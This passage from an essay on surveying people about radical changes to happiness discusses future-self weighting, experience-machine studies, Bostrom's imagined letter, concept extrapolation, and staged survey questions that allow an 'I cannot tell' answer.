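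Giving less weight to unfamiliar selves protects her from the drug, but it can also count against real improvement, because similarity can't show whether a change is good. A man who would lose a deep prejudice by living abroad might give his more tolerant future self little weight because the two of them share few values.

Every self must also use the same scale. Parenthood might change the woman's standards, so that a 9 from her future self as a mother would be an 8 on the scale she uses now. With the second set of weights, having a child would then score 6.3, below the alternative's 6.6. Pettigrew's method therefore also faces the problem of reporting change, which is harder to solve here because one of the judges doesn't exist yet.

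In a survey, researchers could ask people how good a life would be by their present values, and how good they think it would be by the values they would probably develop. It may be best to keep the two answers separate instead of averaging them. If both favour the same option, it doesn't matter how they are weighted. If they conflict, an agency can see that more information about the option may not resolve the conflict.

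### The experience machine

People can be asked about lives that no one has lived, and their answers can depend on where the imagined person starts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes a machine that gives people any experiences they choose. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug in. He concludes that people want to do things and to be a certain way, not just to have experiences.

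Felipe De Brigard tested a reversed version in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could now leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% wanted to stay, compared with 50% of those told they were really wealthy artists in Monaco and 87% of those told they were really in prison.

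If people valued contact with reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave. In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers found that only 16% of people would enter Nozick's machine. The samples and scenarios differ, but we would expect a large gap between the 16% who would enter and the 46% who would stay if many people favour the life they already have, as Knetsch's students favoured the mug or chocolate they were holding.

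People may also refuse to enter the machine because they worry that it will break down or that their children will miss them. People already inside may stay because they don't want to lose their friends, even if those friends were never real. These reasons can affect a decision without showing which life is better for the person living it.

Weijers tried to remove these influences by asking about a stranger who, without knowing it, had already spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. When asked which would be best for the stranger alone, people were almost evenly divided, with slightly more choosing the machine. This is closer to a welfare question than whether someone would plug in, although people may care less about reality when the life is somebody else's.

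A survey about a change no one has lived through should therefore vary the starting point. It could describe the happiness treatment to a random half of respondents as something they might take, and to the other half as something they had always had and might lose. Comparing the two groups would show how much the starting point affected the answers, but not which starting point was right.

### Invented testimony

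*Letter from Utopia* (2008), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a life nobody has lived. Its imagined writer is a possible future self of the reader, with a far longer life, a far greater mind and far deeper happiness. He asks the reader to remember one of her best moments, and presents it as a small hint of what his life is like all the time. He also admits that human words for happiness don't really fit what he feels.

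The letter works partly by extending a familiar experience. A reader who remembers an hour of great joy knows something about joy, though she may have forgotten how much better it was than an ordinary afternoon. From that memory, she can see one way her life could improve, but not how far it could improve or whether a life made up only of such hours would still feel joyful.

Someone else made up the memories of the letter's author, so he is not a witness, and neither were the simulated older selves. He also comes from a future in which everything went well. A fair collection would include a letter from someone who took the same path and misses being sad at sad films, and one from someone who can't understand why the reader would ask. Readers could then see which parts of their answers depended on a writer's choices.

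Even a truthful letter would face Harman's objection. Someone transformed by immense happiness would probably be glad of the change, just as Paul's vampires are glad to be vampires. His gladness would be evidence of how he feels, but the reader would still have to judge whether becoming like him would be good for her.

### Extending the idea of happiness

In ordinary life, a happy person usually feels pleasure, takes an interest in things, smiles and says that life is good. Because these signs tend to appear together, people seldom need to decide which of them happiness consists in. A radical change could leave a person with some of these signs but not others.

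Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "concept extrapolation" for carrying a concept into such unfamiliar cases. In one example, from a benchmark he and his colleagues published in 2022, a computer learns to sort pictures of faces with the word "happy" or "sad" printed on them. In the labelled examples, the expression always matches the word, so sorting by either one gives perfect results. In new pictures, some smiling faces have the word "sad" on them. The labels alone don't determine whether the computer should sort by the expression or the word.

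In Armstrong's approach, the computer forms several interpretations that fit all the old examples, finds new cases where they disagree, and then asks a person or acts cautiously. If it settled on one interpretation too early, it could be confidently wrong.

Questions about altered happiness need similar care. One such question might compare treatment A, which gives constant pleasure but removes interest in everything else, with treatment B, which gives a keen interest in everything but no extra pleasure.

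| Usual sign of happiness | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling pleasure | Much more | The same |
| Caring about things and pursuing them | Much less | Much more |
| Saying that life is good | Probably more | Probably more |

The question "Would this person be happier?" now has more than one reasonable interpretation. Suppose half of the respondents judge happiness mainly by pleasure and score life with treatment A at 9 out of 10, and the other half judge it mainly by caring and score it at 2. The average of 5.5 would describe neither group's view. Researchers should report both scores and the interpretation behind each.

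Past use of the word "happy" may not settle how it applies to changes that alter the person judging them or that no one has lived through, because people have had no reason to use it for such cases. Extending the concept then means partly discovering what people already cared about and partly making a new decision, as in the dispute over whether preferences are discovered or constructed. Choosing one definition before the survey would make the answers easier to compare, but it would also let the researchers make that decision without telling anyone.

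### What people can contribute

People can't report what the new life is like, but they can say what they care about in familiar lives and how far they think the same reasons apply to unfamiliar ones. A survey can move away from familiar lives in stages. The first might describe a woman who gets over a bad mood in an hour instead of a day. In the second, her ordinary days feel as good as her best day last year. In the third, she never feels sad, even at her brother's funeral. In the fourth, her pleasure is stronger than any a human has felt.

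People who have always been cheerful can describe what the early stages are like. Some people may be able to describe part of the later stages, but no one has experienced the last one. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation, can describe part of a later stage because she feels almost no pain or anxiety. But she has always been that way, so she can't say how it feels to become so at 50.

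At each stage, researchers could ask respondents what the woman would still do, how good her life would be for her, and which facts would change their answer. A respondent might approve of the first two changes but object to the third because the woman would no longer grieve for people she loved. The researchers could then ask about a version where she grieves but recovers quickly. If the respondent no longer objects, the original objection was to losing grief rather than to happiness itself.

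Small steps can also lead people to accept a change they would have rejected if asked about it directly. Someone who says yes three times may feel obliged to say yes again. The first stage can influence later answers too, so half of the respondents should start with the most extreme case and work back. Afterwards, everyone could see their answers side by side and change any that no longer seemed right.

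Respondents also need to be allowed to answer "I cannot tell". Otherwise researchers would record a precise number for someone who has no view, much as they record a refusal to trade years in a time trade-off as perfect health.

People may choose this answer because they lack a fact, because they can't imagine the life, or because they think the two lives can't be compared. More information may help people who lack a fact, and a better preview may help those who can't imagine the life. If the lives really can't be compared, neither will produce a ranking. A follow-up question would also help identify people who only wanted to finish quickly.

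Suppose that 45 of 100 respondents say the treatment would make life better, 15 say worse and 40 cannot tell. Dropping the last group would put support at 75% (45 of 60). If everyone in that group later made up their minds, support could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. An agency considering an irreversible treatment should see that range, and the reasons people gave for not answering, before it sees the 75%.
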